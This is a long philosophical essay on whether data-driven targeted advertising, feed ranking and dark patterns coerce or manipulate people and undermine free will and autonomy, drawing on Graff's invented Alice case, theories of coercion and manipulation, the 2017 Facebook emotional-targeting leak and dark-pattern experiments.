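# Manipulation, targeted advertising and free will

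## What the question asks and how data-driven persuasion works

In targeted persuasion, someone uses data about particular people to decide what message to send, when to send it or whom to send it to. Advertisements on social media are the most familiar kind. The ranked feeds around those advertisements use much the same data, and AI chatbots can tailor an argument to the person they are talking with. Critics often complain that these techniques, unlike billboards, take away people's power to make up their own minds. Philosophers have long called a power of this sort free will, and they disagree about what it requires. So whether targeted persuasion removes free will depends partly on what free will requires and partly on how the persuasion affects a choice.

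In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Joris Graff (2025) gives an invented case that illustrates most of the difficulty. One evening Alice opens Sharely, a social media site, and scrolls past photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs. She has spent all her recent free evenings at home, and the photos make her more and more dissatisfied with that. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She follows the link, notices a concert the next weekend by a band she knows slightly and vaguely likes, and invites her friend Brandon. He agrees, and she buys two tickets.

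A neural network (software that adjusts itself to fit patterns in data) produced this sequence. Sharely's owner, a company called Telos, trains the network to make users stay longer and click on more advertisements, because it earns more when they do. The network has detected that people with profiles like Alice's tend to click on advertisements for nights out just after seeing their friends on nights out, especially in the evening. Graff later adds that Alice had decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French.

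Nobody in this story lies or makes a threat. Alice wanted to go, at least at that moment, and she could have closed the page. Graff still thinks the decision may no longer really be her own. He also considers a version in which Brandon happens to send her the same invitation while she is feeling low, without an advertisement. In another, her insecurity has nothing to do with Sharely, and the software merely detects it from her clicks and cursor movements. These variations are useful because they keep Alice's mood the same while changing where it came from and who profits from it.

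### Free will, determinism and autonomy

Free will is the control over one's choices that a person needs to be morally responsible for them, that is, to deserve praise or blame. Some philosophers define it this way and leave open what the control consists of, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). Two common ideas about this control are that the person could have chosen otherwise and that the person is the source of the choice.

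Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, seems to threaten both. If it is true, only one future was open to Alice that evening, and conditions that guaranteed she would buy the tickets were in place before she was born. Incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will in a deterministic world, while compatibilists hold that people can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes compatibilists who argue that a determined person can still do otherwise in the sense that matters from those who argue that responsibility never required that ability.

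Advertising is mostly a problem for compatibilists. Someone who accepts determinism and thinks it rules out free will already has an answer about Alice. Her choice was unfree, and so was every choice anyone made before Sharely existed, so the advertisement changed nothing. A compatibilist has to separate the causes that leave a choice free from the causes that don't, and a well-timed advertisement is a hard case for any such line. (Incompatibilists who think that determinism is false, and that people do sometimes choose freely, need a line of their own.)

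In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. This standard is too generous. Alice meets it, but so does someone in the grip of a psychotic hallucination who does what they want unhindered, and few would call that person free. Later compatibilists therefore add conditions on how people come to want and choose what they do, and targeted persuasion might violate these conditions.

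Personal autonomy is a related idea that writers on technology invoke at least as often. It means governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that autonomy differs from responsibility in that people can govern themselves without being able to tell right from wrong, so an autonomous person may do something wrong without being to blame.

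Autonomy and free will also differ in scale. Graff follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating autonomy as an ideal for a whole life, in which a person is, to some degree, at least part author of how their life goes. One evening at a concert hardly affects Alice's autonomy. But if she keeps spending her evenings on whatever Sharely has made attractive and never learns French, her life is less autonomous than it could have been, because she did not author that part of it. She might still have bought each ticket freely and been fully responsible for doing so. Graff's thesis is about autonomy, so accepting it does not commit a reader to any view about free will.

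### Ordinary and global manipulation

The word "manipulation" causes a similar confusion because philosophers use it for two very different things. One is ordinary manipulation, which most people have both used and experienced. It is influence that is neither rational persuasion (offering what one takes to be good reasons) nor coercion (making a threat that leaves the alternatives unacceptable). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. He might now charm her, make her feel guilty, nag, exaggerate the drawbacks, warn her that her friends will disapprove, or make her feel bad about herself and then present his option as the cure.

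In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually refers to a hypothetical case in which a neuroscientist, a god or a perfect brainwasher reprograms most or all of a person's values, and the person then acts on the new ones. Most people intuitively judge that victims of this global manipulation lack free will. Incompatibilists use this intuition as a premise, arguing that life in a deterministic universe is relevantly like being such a victim.

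If complete manipulation removes free will entirely, everyday manipulation might remove a little of it. Few philosophers have examined whether it does, and the encyclopedia lists only two exceptions, Long (2014) and Todd (2013). The advertisement that reached Alice, if it is manipulation at all, belongs with Irving's everyday tactics. It left nearly all of her values unchanged, so any argument that applies the conclusion about brainwashed people to her must justify that step.

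### From data to influence

What sets Alice's case apart from Irving's is the machinery, which works in roughly six steps.

Data-driven persuasion starts with recording people's behaviour. According to Graff, Facebook records clicks, likes, shares, comments, cursor movements, time spent reading each post and physical location, and until 2021 it also recorded biometric data. Partner websites supply more data. Elsewhere on the web, advertising companies combine their separate records of a person into one profile by matching the cookies (small identifying files) that each company has placed in that person's browser.

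Software then uses the record to infer what the person is like and what they are likely to do. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, compares the reasoning of an insurer with that of a recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. The recommender predicts that a user will probably engage with a certain kind of content because other people who share some property with that user did. An insurer works with categories it can name, such as young drivers with one accident, while a recommender forms its own, which may match no category that people would recognise. In 2018 some Black Netflix users reported that the films offered to them seemed chosen for their race. Netflix replied that it does not ask for users' race. Both can be true, because a system trained only to predict viewing can end up sorting people by race if race goes along with what they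 watch.

Advertisers can then choose an audience by age, place or interest, and the platform uses models to find the people in that group who are most likely to respond. Facebook gives users a partial explanation under the heading "Why am I seeing this ad?" In an example that Graff takes from a Meta executive, the explanation for a bath bomb ad is that the user had interacted with ads about personal care and posts about haircare, and had visited personal care websites that share data with Facebook. The explanation omits why the ad appeared when it did.

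When a page or an app loads with space for an advertisement, software can auction that space before the page finishes loading. Bidders receive some information about the viewer and make their offers, and the winner's advertisement appears at once. The value of the space can depend on timing. Suppose that a ticket seller will pay $2 for a click. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, showing the advertisement brings in 2 cents on average. If people who have just seen their friends at a party click three times as often, the same space in front of the same viewer is worth 6 cents at that moment. The price can go up without anyone labeling the viewer as lonely, as long as the data used in the prediction vary with how she feels.

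The posts around the advertisement go through a ranking of their own. Brown takes a four-stage description from work by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in 2022. The platform removes or flags posts that break its rules, cuts the remainder to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each one, and finally adjusts the order, for instance so that one person's posts don't fill the screen. A simplified formula for the scoring stage is:

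Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" is the estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends on a post. As an invented example, two posts might appear in Alice's feed: a friend's party photo and a short French lesson. Assume none of the three penalties applies to either post.

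| | Weight | Party photo | French lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 → 2.00 | 0.2 → 0.80 |
| **Score** | | **2.80** | **1.03** |

The photo easily outscores the French lesson, and most of its score comes from dwell time, the signal that involves the least deciding. Even if Alice were certain to like the lesson, its score would rise only to 1.93. The penalties don't help her either, because they apply to fake accounts, bad news sources and clickbait, and the photo is a genuine one from a real friend. The formula has no term for her plan to learn French, which can count only to the extent that it already shows up in what she clicks and watches. This is the starting point for Brown's argument that such systems work against people's considered desires.

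Real platforms generally use separate algorithms for posts, searches and advertisements, and combine them with settings that people choose by hand. Graff acknowledges that Sharely, where one network arranges the whole timeline, is a simplification. The simplification matters to the example because software that ranks only posts is not rewarded for making Alice ready for a concert advertisement, unless somebody also trains it on advertising clicks.

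The last step is to test and keep what works. A designer can show two versions of an advertisement to different users and drop the one that gets fewer clicks. Training a ranking model does something similar without a designer choosing the versions. Training reinforces settings that lead to longer visits and more clicks, and changes those that give disappointing results. Companies can also test how changes affect users' feelings. *Consumer Cases*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, recounts that for one week in January 2012 Facebook altered how much emotional expression 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. The company did not add "research" to the uses of personal data in its policy until four months later. Such testing and targeting often change what people do less than one might expect from such elaborate methods.

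### The leaked document of 2017

Sharely is fictional, but in 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document that raised the possibility of advertisers targeting people according to their moods. As summarised in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how the company could work out from posts and interactions when users as young as 14 felt "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure", and how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

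In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook denied offering "tools to target people based on their emotional state". The company said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the work to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had skipped its normal review.

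Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, contradicts this in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), where she told a Senate subcommittee that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company. By her account, Facebook analysed posts (including deleted ones), photos and private conversations to understand users' emotional states, added financial and health data from brokers, and sold advertisers access to the people it had profiled, including vulnerable teenagers. In a letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) relayed her more specific allegation that if a girl took down a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight loss supplements.

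Grassley also published internal messages from the time of the leak. Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether it was right that the company could not confirm that it didn't target people based on their insecurities or feelings. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." By September 2025 Meta had not disputed the messages' accuracy, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). The three senators also cited a 2014 Facebook study of what leads people aged 13 to 24 to share material from brands, and thought it appeared to contradict the denial. That seems a stretch, because marketers can learn about young people's emotions from a study of 1,000 respondents without gaining any way to identify which individuals are anxious.

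The messages are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim than the one Wynn-Williams makes. They show that a senior privacy official could not rule out emotional targeting, which doesn't prove that it happened. But they also fit what is known about how these systems learn. Facebook's denial was about tools. Even if a company gives advertisers no option to target insecure people, its models can still send advertisements to them, because insecurity shows in behaviour and that behaviour predicts clicks. The Netflix case followed the same pattern. Whether Facebook's systems did this to teenagers remains unproven.

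### The argument to be tested

The worry about free will can now take the form of a short argument.

1. A choice is free only if it meets condition C.
2. Targeted persuasion often stops choices from meeting C.
3. So targeted persuasion often makes choices unfree.

The first premise is philosophical and the second is largely factual. The argument works only if C is the same condition in both, and it is easy to switch conditions without noticing. Hardly anyone would deny that a free choice requires some ability to respond to reasons, or that advertisements often keep people from choosing calmly and with their long-term plans in view. But being able to respond to reasons is a weaker condition than choosing in that way. If C is the weaker condition, the second premise is in doubt. If C is the stronger one, many choices that have nothing to do with advertising are also unfree, including Alice's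 yes to Brandon when he happens to write on a bad evening.

The word "stops" also assumes that people would otherwise choose freely, but they often choose out of habit or on a whim without any algorithm's influence. Graff discusses a version of this objection by Nys and Engelen, and replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that social media algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that daily life does not. This is a claim about comparative risk, and it needs evidence.

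Compatibilists offer three main candidates for C. One is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act differently when the reasons differ. To apply it to Alice, we ask whether she would have kept her money if the tickets had cost three times as much, or if she had faced an exam the next morning.

Another possible requirement is that the desire behind the choice be the person's own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, this depends on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. Alice wanted to go out, but it is less clear that she wanted to be someone who could be led to a ticket seller by other people's party photos.

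The remaining candidate concerns how a person came to have their values. On this view, someone indoctrinated as a child might respond to reasons and endorse every desire they have, yet still be living by the values of the people who indoctrinated them. For Alice, the test would cover how she came to care about nights out, well before that evening, and how much years of scrolling contributed.

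## How coercion differs from persuasion, and where interface pressure falls

Suppose a robber tells a woman, "Your money or your life," and she hands over her purse. Few people would say she gave it freely, and few would blame her even if the money belonged to her employer. Coercion of this kind seems to make a choice unfree if any everyday influence does, so we can ask whether any targeted persuasion works the same way.

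Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version of his conditions. Applied to the robbery, they are:

1. The robber aims to stop the woman from keeping her purse.
2. He communicates something to her.
3. What he communicates is that if she keeps the purse, he will bring about a consequence that makes keeping it less desirable to her than giving it up.
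4. She finds this credible.
5. She gives up the purse.
6. Part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The last two conditions require coercion to succeed. If the victim runs away, the robber has only attempted coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. By Nozick's conditions, the robber has not coerced that person either. Some philosophers drop the requirement of success, since a robber does much the same thing whether or not the victim gives in. This disagreement hardly matters for questions about responsibility, because if someone defies a threat, there is no coerced act to excuse.

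### Telling a threat from an offer

The third condition is harder to apply than it looks. The ticket seller whose advertisement reached Alice also made a conditional proposal, that she could go to the concert only if she paid. Any offer or threat can take this form. They are usually separated by whether the proposal would leave the person worse off, as a threat would and an offer would not, but this test requires a baseline for comparison.

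Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline, which he described as the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the person likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. The woman would rather lose her purse than be shot, and people who keep their purses don't normally get shot, so the robber has made a threat. Alice's less attractive outcome is to keep her money and miss the concert, which would have happened anyway, so the ticket seller has made an offer.

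"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Measured against what usually happens, this is an offer, but most people would call it a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The philosopher Michael Gorr thought that preferences should then settle every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so this view would wrongly imply that a utility coerces customers when it cuts them off for not paying.

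Alan Wertheimer gave a more stable answer in a 1987 book. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. A threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The robber's demand meets both tests, since the woman is entitled to keep her money and her life and it would be unreasonable to expect her to risk being shot. The slave owner's proposal is a threat too, whatever he did on previous mornings. A threat to trample someone's flowers might be wrongful but would rarely leave them without a reasonable alternative.

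This answer has trouble with justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting legitimately, but, as Kiener notes, the order still seems coercive. Some philosophers therefore define coercion without mentioning rights. Wertheimer's version still suits digital services, though, because people usually disagree about exactly what users of those services are entitled to.

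### The coerced person still responds to reasons

Harry Frankfurt defined coercion much more narrowly, because he wanted it to remove responsibility. He required that the victim be unable to resist the desire to avoid the penalty and prefer not to be moved by that desire. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of someone with a pathological terror of bees, who gives in to the threat of a sting even while recognising that accepting the sting would be more reasonable. Someone who hands over a purse after calmly judging that it is worth less than their life is under duress, in Frankfurt's terms, but still chooses and is still responsible.

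Frankfurt also drew two conclusions that many people find odd. The first is that an offer can coerce someone if it is irresistible and the person hates being moved by it. An example is a man who despises his craving for fame but cannot turn down a chance at it. The second is that whether pressure comes from a person makes no difference to how free someone is. A traveller who avoids the left-hand road because someone threatens to start an avalanche there is no less free than one who avoids it because an avalanche is about to fall there naturally.

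Few philosophers accept Frankfurt's high bar, but it exposes a puzzle, because most robbery victims respond to reasons very well. The woman would have kept her purse if the robber had been unarmed. White (2017) points out in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* that threats work mainly by changing what a person has reason to do, and that acting rationally normally consists of responding to such changes. He adds that someone who pays to stay alive fully endorses the wish to stay alive. There may also be nothing suspicious about how the woman came to value her life. A coerced choice can therefore meet all three conditions that compatibilists have proposed for free choice: it can respond to reasons, come from a desire that is the person's own, and rest on values with an acceptable history.

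Other writers agree that coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes coercion as going through the target's rational capacities, but only in the sense that it tries to overwhelm them. Carla Bagnoli argues in *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress* (2018) that a threat, unlike physical force, succeeds only if the victim takes part by deliberating.

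Nobody blames the woman for giving away her employer's money, probably because she was justified. A person is excused if they lacked control, and justified if what they did was acceptable in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that since many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally, most cases of reduced responsibility under coercion will rest on justification. If so, the woman had the control that responsibility requires and used it sensibly.

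That moves the main wrong of coercion from her psychology to what the robber did. White compares a boss who threatens to fire an employee for late reports with one who threatens to slash the employee's tyres. The employee might much prefer to lose the tyres, so the tyre threat puts less pressure on him, but it is the objectionable one because the boss has no right to carry it out. White argues that a coercer makes the victim responsible for preventing something the coercer ought not to do anyway. "Coercive" and "unfree" are therefore different charges against a digital service, because a company could coerce its users while leaving their free will intact.

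### Pressure short of coercion

Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which changes a person's options, from manipulation, which he wrote "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts the way the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. The robber removed the option of walking home with both purse and life, while the advertisement removed none of Alice's options. If the advertisement wronged her, it did so by affecting how she chose.

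Nagging and guilt trips don't fit neatly under either coercion or persuasion. Irving, who wanted to talk Tonya out of her plan, might sulk or pester her until she gives in. He need not hide anything or mislead her, as other accounts of manipulation emphasise. Tonya can still go ahead, but she can no longer do so in peace. Irving has slightly changed her options by making one of them less pleasant.

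Some philosophers treat such cases as a middle region between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, imagined a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult, and the three authors classed this as manipulation. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, arranged the whole range by force:

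compulsion proper → compulsive pressure → coercion proper → coercive pressure → manipulation → persuasion → enticement → simple requests

He thought the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act falls somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale. This is vague, but it captures the idea that pressure comes in degrees and that most of it doesn't force people to act.

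A scale of pressure has its own problems. Feinberg measured pressure largely by how the person being pressured felt about the alternatives, so a very tempting offer could count as coercive, as could a threat to pat someone on the back if that person dreaded it. The scale also doesn't cover every kind of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

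### Paying to avoid tracking

In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either accept personalised advertising, and the tracking it requires, or pay for a version without advertisements. The paid version cost €9.99 a month on the web, and users who wanted neither option had to stop using the services.

Meta's proposal was an offer when compared with what usually happens, since Facebook had tracked its users for years and now they could pay to avoid the advertisements. If the comparison is with what users are entitled to, the answer depends on whether they have a right to refuse tracking without paying or losing the service. If they have that right, Meta was proposing to withhold something it owed them unless they gave up money or data, which is a threat in Wertheimer's sense. Otherwise, Meta resembles any business that charges for its product.

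EU law supports the second reading, at least for the largest platforms. Under the Digital Markets Act, if users refuse to let such a platform combine their personal data across services, it must still offer them a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The European Commission decided that Meta's choice between consenting and paying did not meet this requirement, and fined the company €200 million in April 2025. By then Meta had cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free version whose advertisements used less data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had committed to letting EU users choose, from January 2026, between fully personalised advertisements and ones that used less of their data. The Commission said it would then collect evidence on how the new model worked.

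A legal breach doesn't settle whether Meta coerced anyone. Wertheimer's second test is whether users had any reasonable choice except to give in, and most users probably did, since they could pay about the price of a sandwich or close the account. It's different for someone who can't afford the fee and whose employer or child's school makes its announcements only on Facebook. Frankfurt held that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat if they need it badly, can't readily get it elsewhere and face an unfair price, but few people need Instagram that badly.

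David Zimmerman argues that an offer can coerce if the person making it has blocked better alternatives. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. A platform would come closer to this if it kept people from moving to rivals, for instance by making it impossible to take their contacts with them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the coercion in the island example seems to lie in stopping the boats. The wage offer looks more like exploitation.

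### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would otherwise be unlikely to make. Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) presented the first published experimental evidence of how well they work. The researchers built an online survey about privacy whose questions were decoys, according to Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*. Near the end, the survey offered participants a data protection and identity theft plan, and the researchers varied how hard it was to refuse. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, though nobody paid and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

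The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the obvious button accepted the "recommended" plan, while declining took further screens and meant choosing a statement that one did not want to protect one's data. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, which people had to wait through, and then a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) reported these results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator:

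| Version | Signed up | Signed up, if people who quit count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version nearly quadrupled the sign-up rate. Even so, most people refused, and the difference between the last two columns implies that about one person in eight abandoned the survey to escape it. This suggests that people had a reasonable alternative. It is more troubling that, among participants who faced dark patterns, those shown a price three times as high were about as likely to sign up. People who were weighing the plan would surely have cared about the price, so many of these participants probably weren't weighing it.

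The aggressive version combined obstruction with confusion, so these sign-up rates don't measure pressure alone. Someone who signs up because they misread a trick question hasn't given in to pressure. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while messages urging people to act now did not increase sign-ups. Of the three effective techniques, only obstruction is clearly the same kind of influence as Irving's nagging.

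A later field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) isolates this effect better. It used a browser extension to randomly vary the design of the cookie banners people saw while browsing. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance more than any other design, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. An extra click is barely pressure on Feinberg's scale, but it can still change what many people do because they don't care enough about any single banner to click again. A technique's effect on behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how coercive it is.

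Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested whether people who care about their privacy can protect it. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, they asked participants to make the privacy settings of a video-streaming site as protective as possible. Obstruction, preselected options and confusing designs still led many of them to give up data. Nagging also worked on its own. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the cookie banners provide, because these participants had a clear goal and the interface kept many of them from reaching it.

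Obstruction can also protect a company from what its users might do. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, November 2026) reports that Meta settled a separate EU case by agreeing to let people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks.

### Where advertising falls

Some digital practices are plainly coercive. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment for the key meet all of Nozick's conditions once the hospital pays, and they usually meet both of Wertheimer's. The same is true of someone who extorts money by threatening to publish intimate photos. Among lawful businesses, the most likely to be coercive are services that people can't reasonably do without and that demand something they have no right to demand. Repeated prompts, buttons that make refusal sound shameful, and cancellation pages that take ten minutes to get through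 pressure people without coercing them. They add a burden to refusing, but usually one that a person could reasonably put up with.

Most advertising does less than this, even when it is precisely targeted. If Alice scrolls past the concert ad, nobody punishes her or asks whether she is sure, and she keeps everything she had. An advertiser who bids more for her attention when she is lonely makes the offer more likely to succeed but no harder to turn down.

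Before the offer, Sharely's software filled her evening with other people's parties, and then it showed her a way to feel better. By the time the advertisement appeared, she was worse off than she would have been without Sharely, which makes Telos look a little like the employer on the island. But Telos never made her mood depend on her answer, and she had other ways to improve it, such as calling Brandon. If Telos wronged her, it did so through the state of mind in which she considered the tickets, which Raz's distinction treats as manipulation rather than coercion.

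## What makes an influence manipulative, and whether an algorithm can manipulate

Raz's phrase about perverting the way a person decides seems to fit Alice's evening, but it isn't a definition. Good teachers, funerals and strong coffee also change how people reach decisions. Philosophers have proposed several ways to pick out the manipulative changes. Each works on some cases and fails on others, so it helps to try them all on the same four:

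- A cinema flashes the words "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience go and buy Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the power of such messages "almost certainly wildly exaggerated", but suppose that this one works.
- A charity runs a clearly labelled advertisement with a photograph of a starving child and a true description of a famine. A viewer feels sorry for the child and gives $20.
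- An app asks its user every morning for access to their contacts. The buttons read "Allow" and "Not now". On the thirtieth morning the user taps "Allow".
- Alice sees the concert advertisement just after her friends' party photos, because people like her tend to click at such moments.

Most people would call the first of these manipulation and excuse the second. Nagging usually counts as manipulation in everyday speech, so a definition that leaves out the app needs justification.

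### Bypassing and hidden influence

The cinema example suggests that manipulation changes what people do by bypassing their capacity to reason and judge, but this is too narrow if taken literally. It would exclude all of Irving's tactics against Tonya, since she goes on thinking about her plan while he flatters or nags her. Alice was also thinking when she read the advertisement, recognised the band and was reminded of Brandon.

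If manipulation is instead any influence that works by something other than reasons, the definition covers too much. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes the scent will attract his date, and it isn't a reason, but few people would call this manipulation. Gruesome films about texting while driving would also count, even though they may help drivers take seriously a danger they already know about.

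*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) proposes that manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Robbery and honest argument aren't manipulation in this sense, because both influence people openly. According to Susser and colleagues, people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played" because they realise they had misunderstood their own motives.

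This account gives the results we would want for the cinema and the charity. It also fits Alice's case quite well. She knows she is looking at an advertisement, but not that its timing depends on signs of her mood, and she would struggle to find out. On this account, manipulation doesn't require a lie. Susser and colleagues think that even a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, although the benefit might justify it.

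The app is the counterexample, because everyone notices the thirtieth request. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt someone or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed, and that once the target notices the influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account. That may be true of a clumsy seducer, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding the pressure, and hiding it wouldn't get them the phone any sooner.

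Some philosophers therefore look for concealment in the manipulator's aims instead. According to the encyclopedia, Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to deny their intentions. These accounts fit Iago, who ruins Othello while posing as his friend, but not the nagging teenager, whose intention is obvious.

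### Trickery and mistakes

An older approach treats manipulation as leading someone astray. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures a person as having three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their decision. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

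One of Noggle's examples shows how this can happen without a lie. Jill fears that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job to make her anxious so that she will give way. Everything he says may be true, but he manipulates her by making an irrelevant fact affect the decision.

On Noggle's account, the charity's appeal is not manipulative. He gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. The speaker uses emotion to move the listener towards the ideal. A fundraiser who showed the same photograph but withheld how much of each donation went on salaries would be manipulating donors.

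For Noggle, the ideals that count are the ones the influencer believes in. Noggle models this on lying, because a liar asserts what they themselves don't believe, whether or not it is true. People can therefore tell whether they are acting manipulatively by examining their own intentions. The account also implies, strangely, that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of another race isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is an advertiser who believes every word of a ridiculous campaign. Noggle accepts both results and points out that we can still condemn the racist for racism. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer has to depend on whether the influencer's beliefs about the ideal are valid.

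Subliminal messages are also a problem for Noggle's definition. Suppose a cinema flashes "Eat fruit" at people it knows wish they wanted fruit. Like behaviour therapy, this isn't manipulation by Noggle's definition, but the audience would probably still feel like puppets.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, as quoted in the encyclopedia, says that manipulation directly influences someone so that they fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in their self-interest. Barnhill thinks everyday usage is inconsistent about whether the person must actually fall short of these ideals or only do so in the manipulator's view.

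Whether Alice was manipulated depends largely on whether her dissatisfaction was faulty. Her feelings about her evenings at home are relevant to whether she should go out, unlike the worry Jack used, which had nothing to do with the holidays. But people post photos of parties far more often than photos of housework, and Sharely's ranking may exaggerate the difference. If Alice came to feel that everyone else was out every night, her dissatisfaction rested on a false impression.

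Trickery accounts explain little about the nagging app, whose user correctly believes that the requests will continue. Noggle can explain some kinds of pressure. Someone who sulks about where to have dinner, for example, is trying to make their own wishes seem more important to the other person than they should. That explanation doesn't fit the app, which doesn't appeal to anyone's sympathy.

His 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, widens the definition to fix this. Its Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure produces akrasia, the mistake of acting against one's own judgment of what would be best. On this account, the app manipulates a user who still thinks on the thirtieth morning that sharing their friends' phone numbers is wrong,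 but shares them anyway.

A second user might calmly decide that handing over the list is better than another year of requests. This user makes no mistake, so by the Mistake Account the app hasn't manipulated them, though it treated both users the same way. It seems odd that whether an app is manipulative should depend on which user gave in. The encyclopedia leaves open whether Noggle's claim about pressure and akrasia will convince people, and cites criticism by Shlomo Cohen.

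### Interfering with reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, uses a series of invented cases to argue against the assumption that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities.

A presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists fills his speeches with Scripture to attract religious voters. He plausibly manipulates them without bypassing their reason, since his plan works only if they infer that he shares their values and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

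One might reply that he subverts their reasoning by putting them in a state where they can't think properly. So Gorin gives the example of a doctor whose 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that he considers futile. The doctor could say that 90 per cent of patients survive it. Instead he says, equally truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she declines. He has used a flaw in human reasoning that was there before he met her, without frightening her or clouding her mind.

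In Gorin's most extreme case, the victim makes no error in reasoning. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. After reflection, Jacques accepts the arguments and kills himself. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments.

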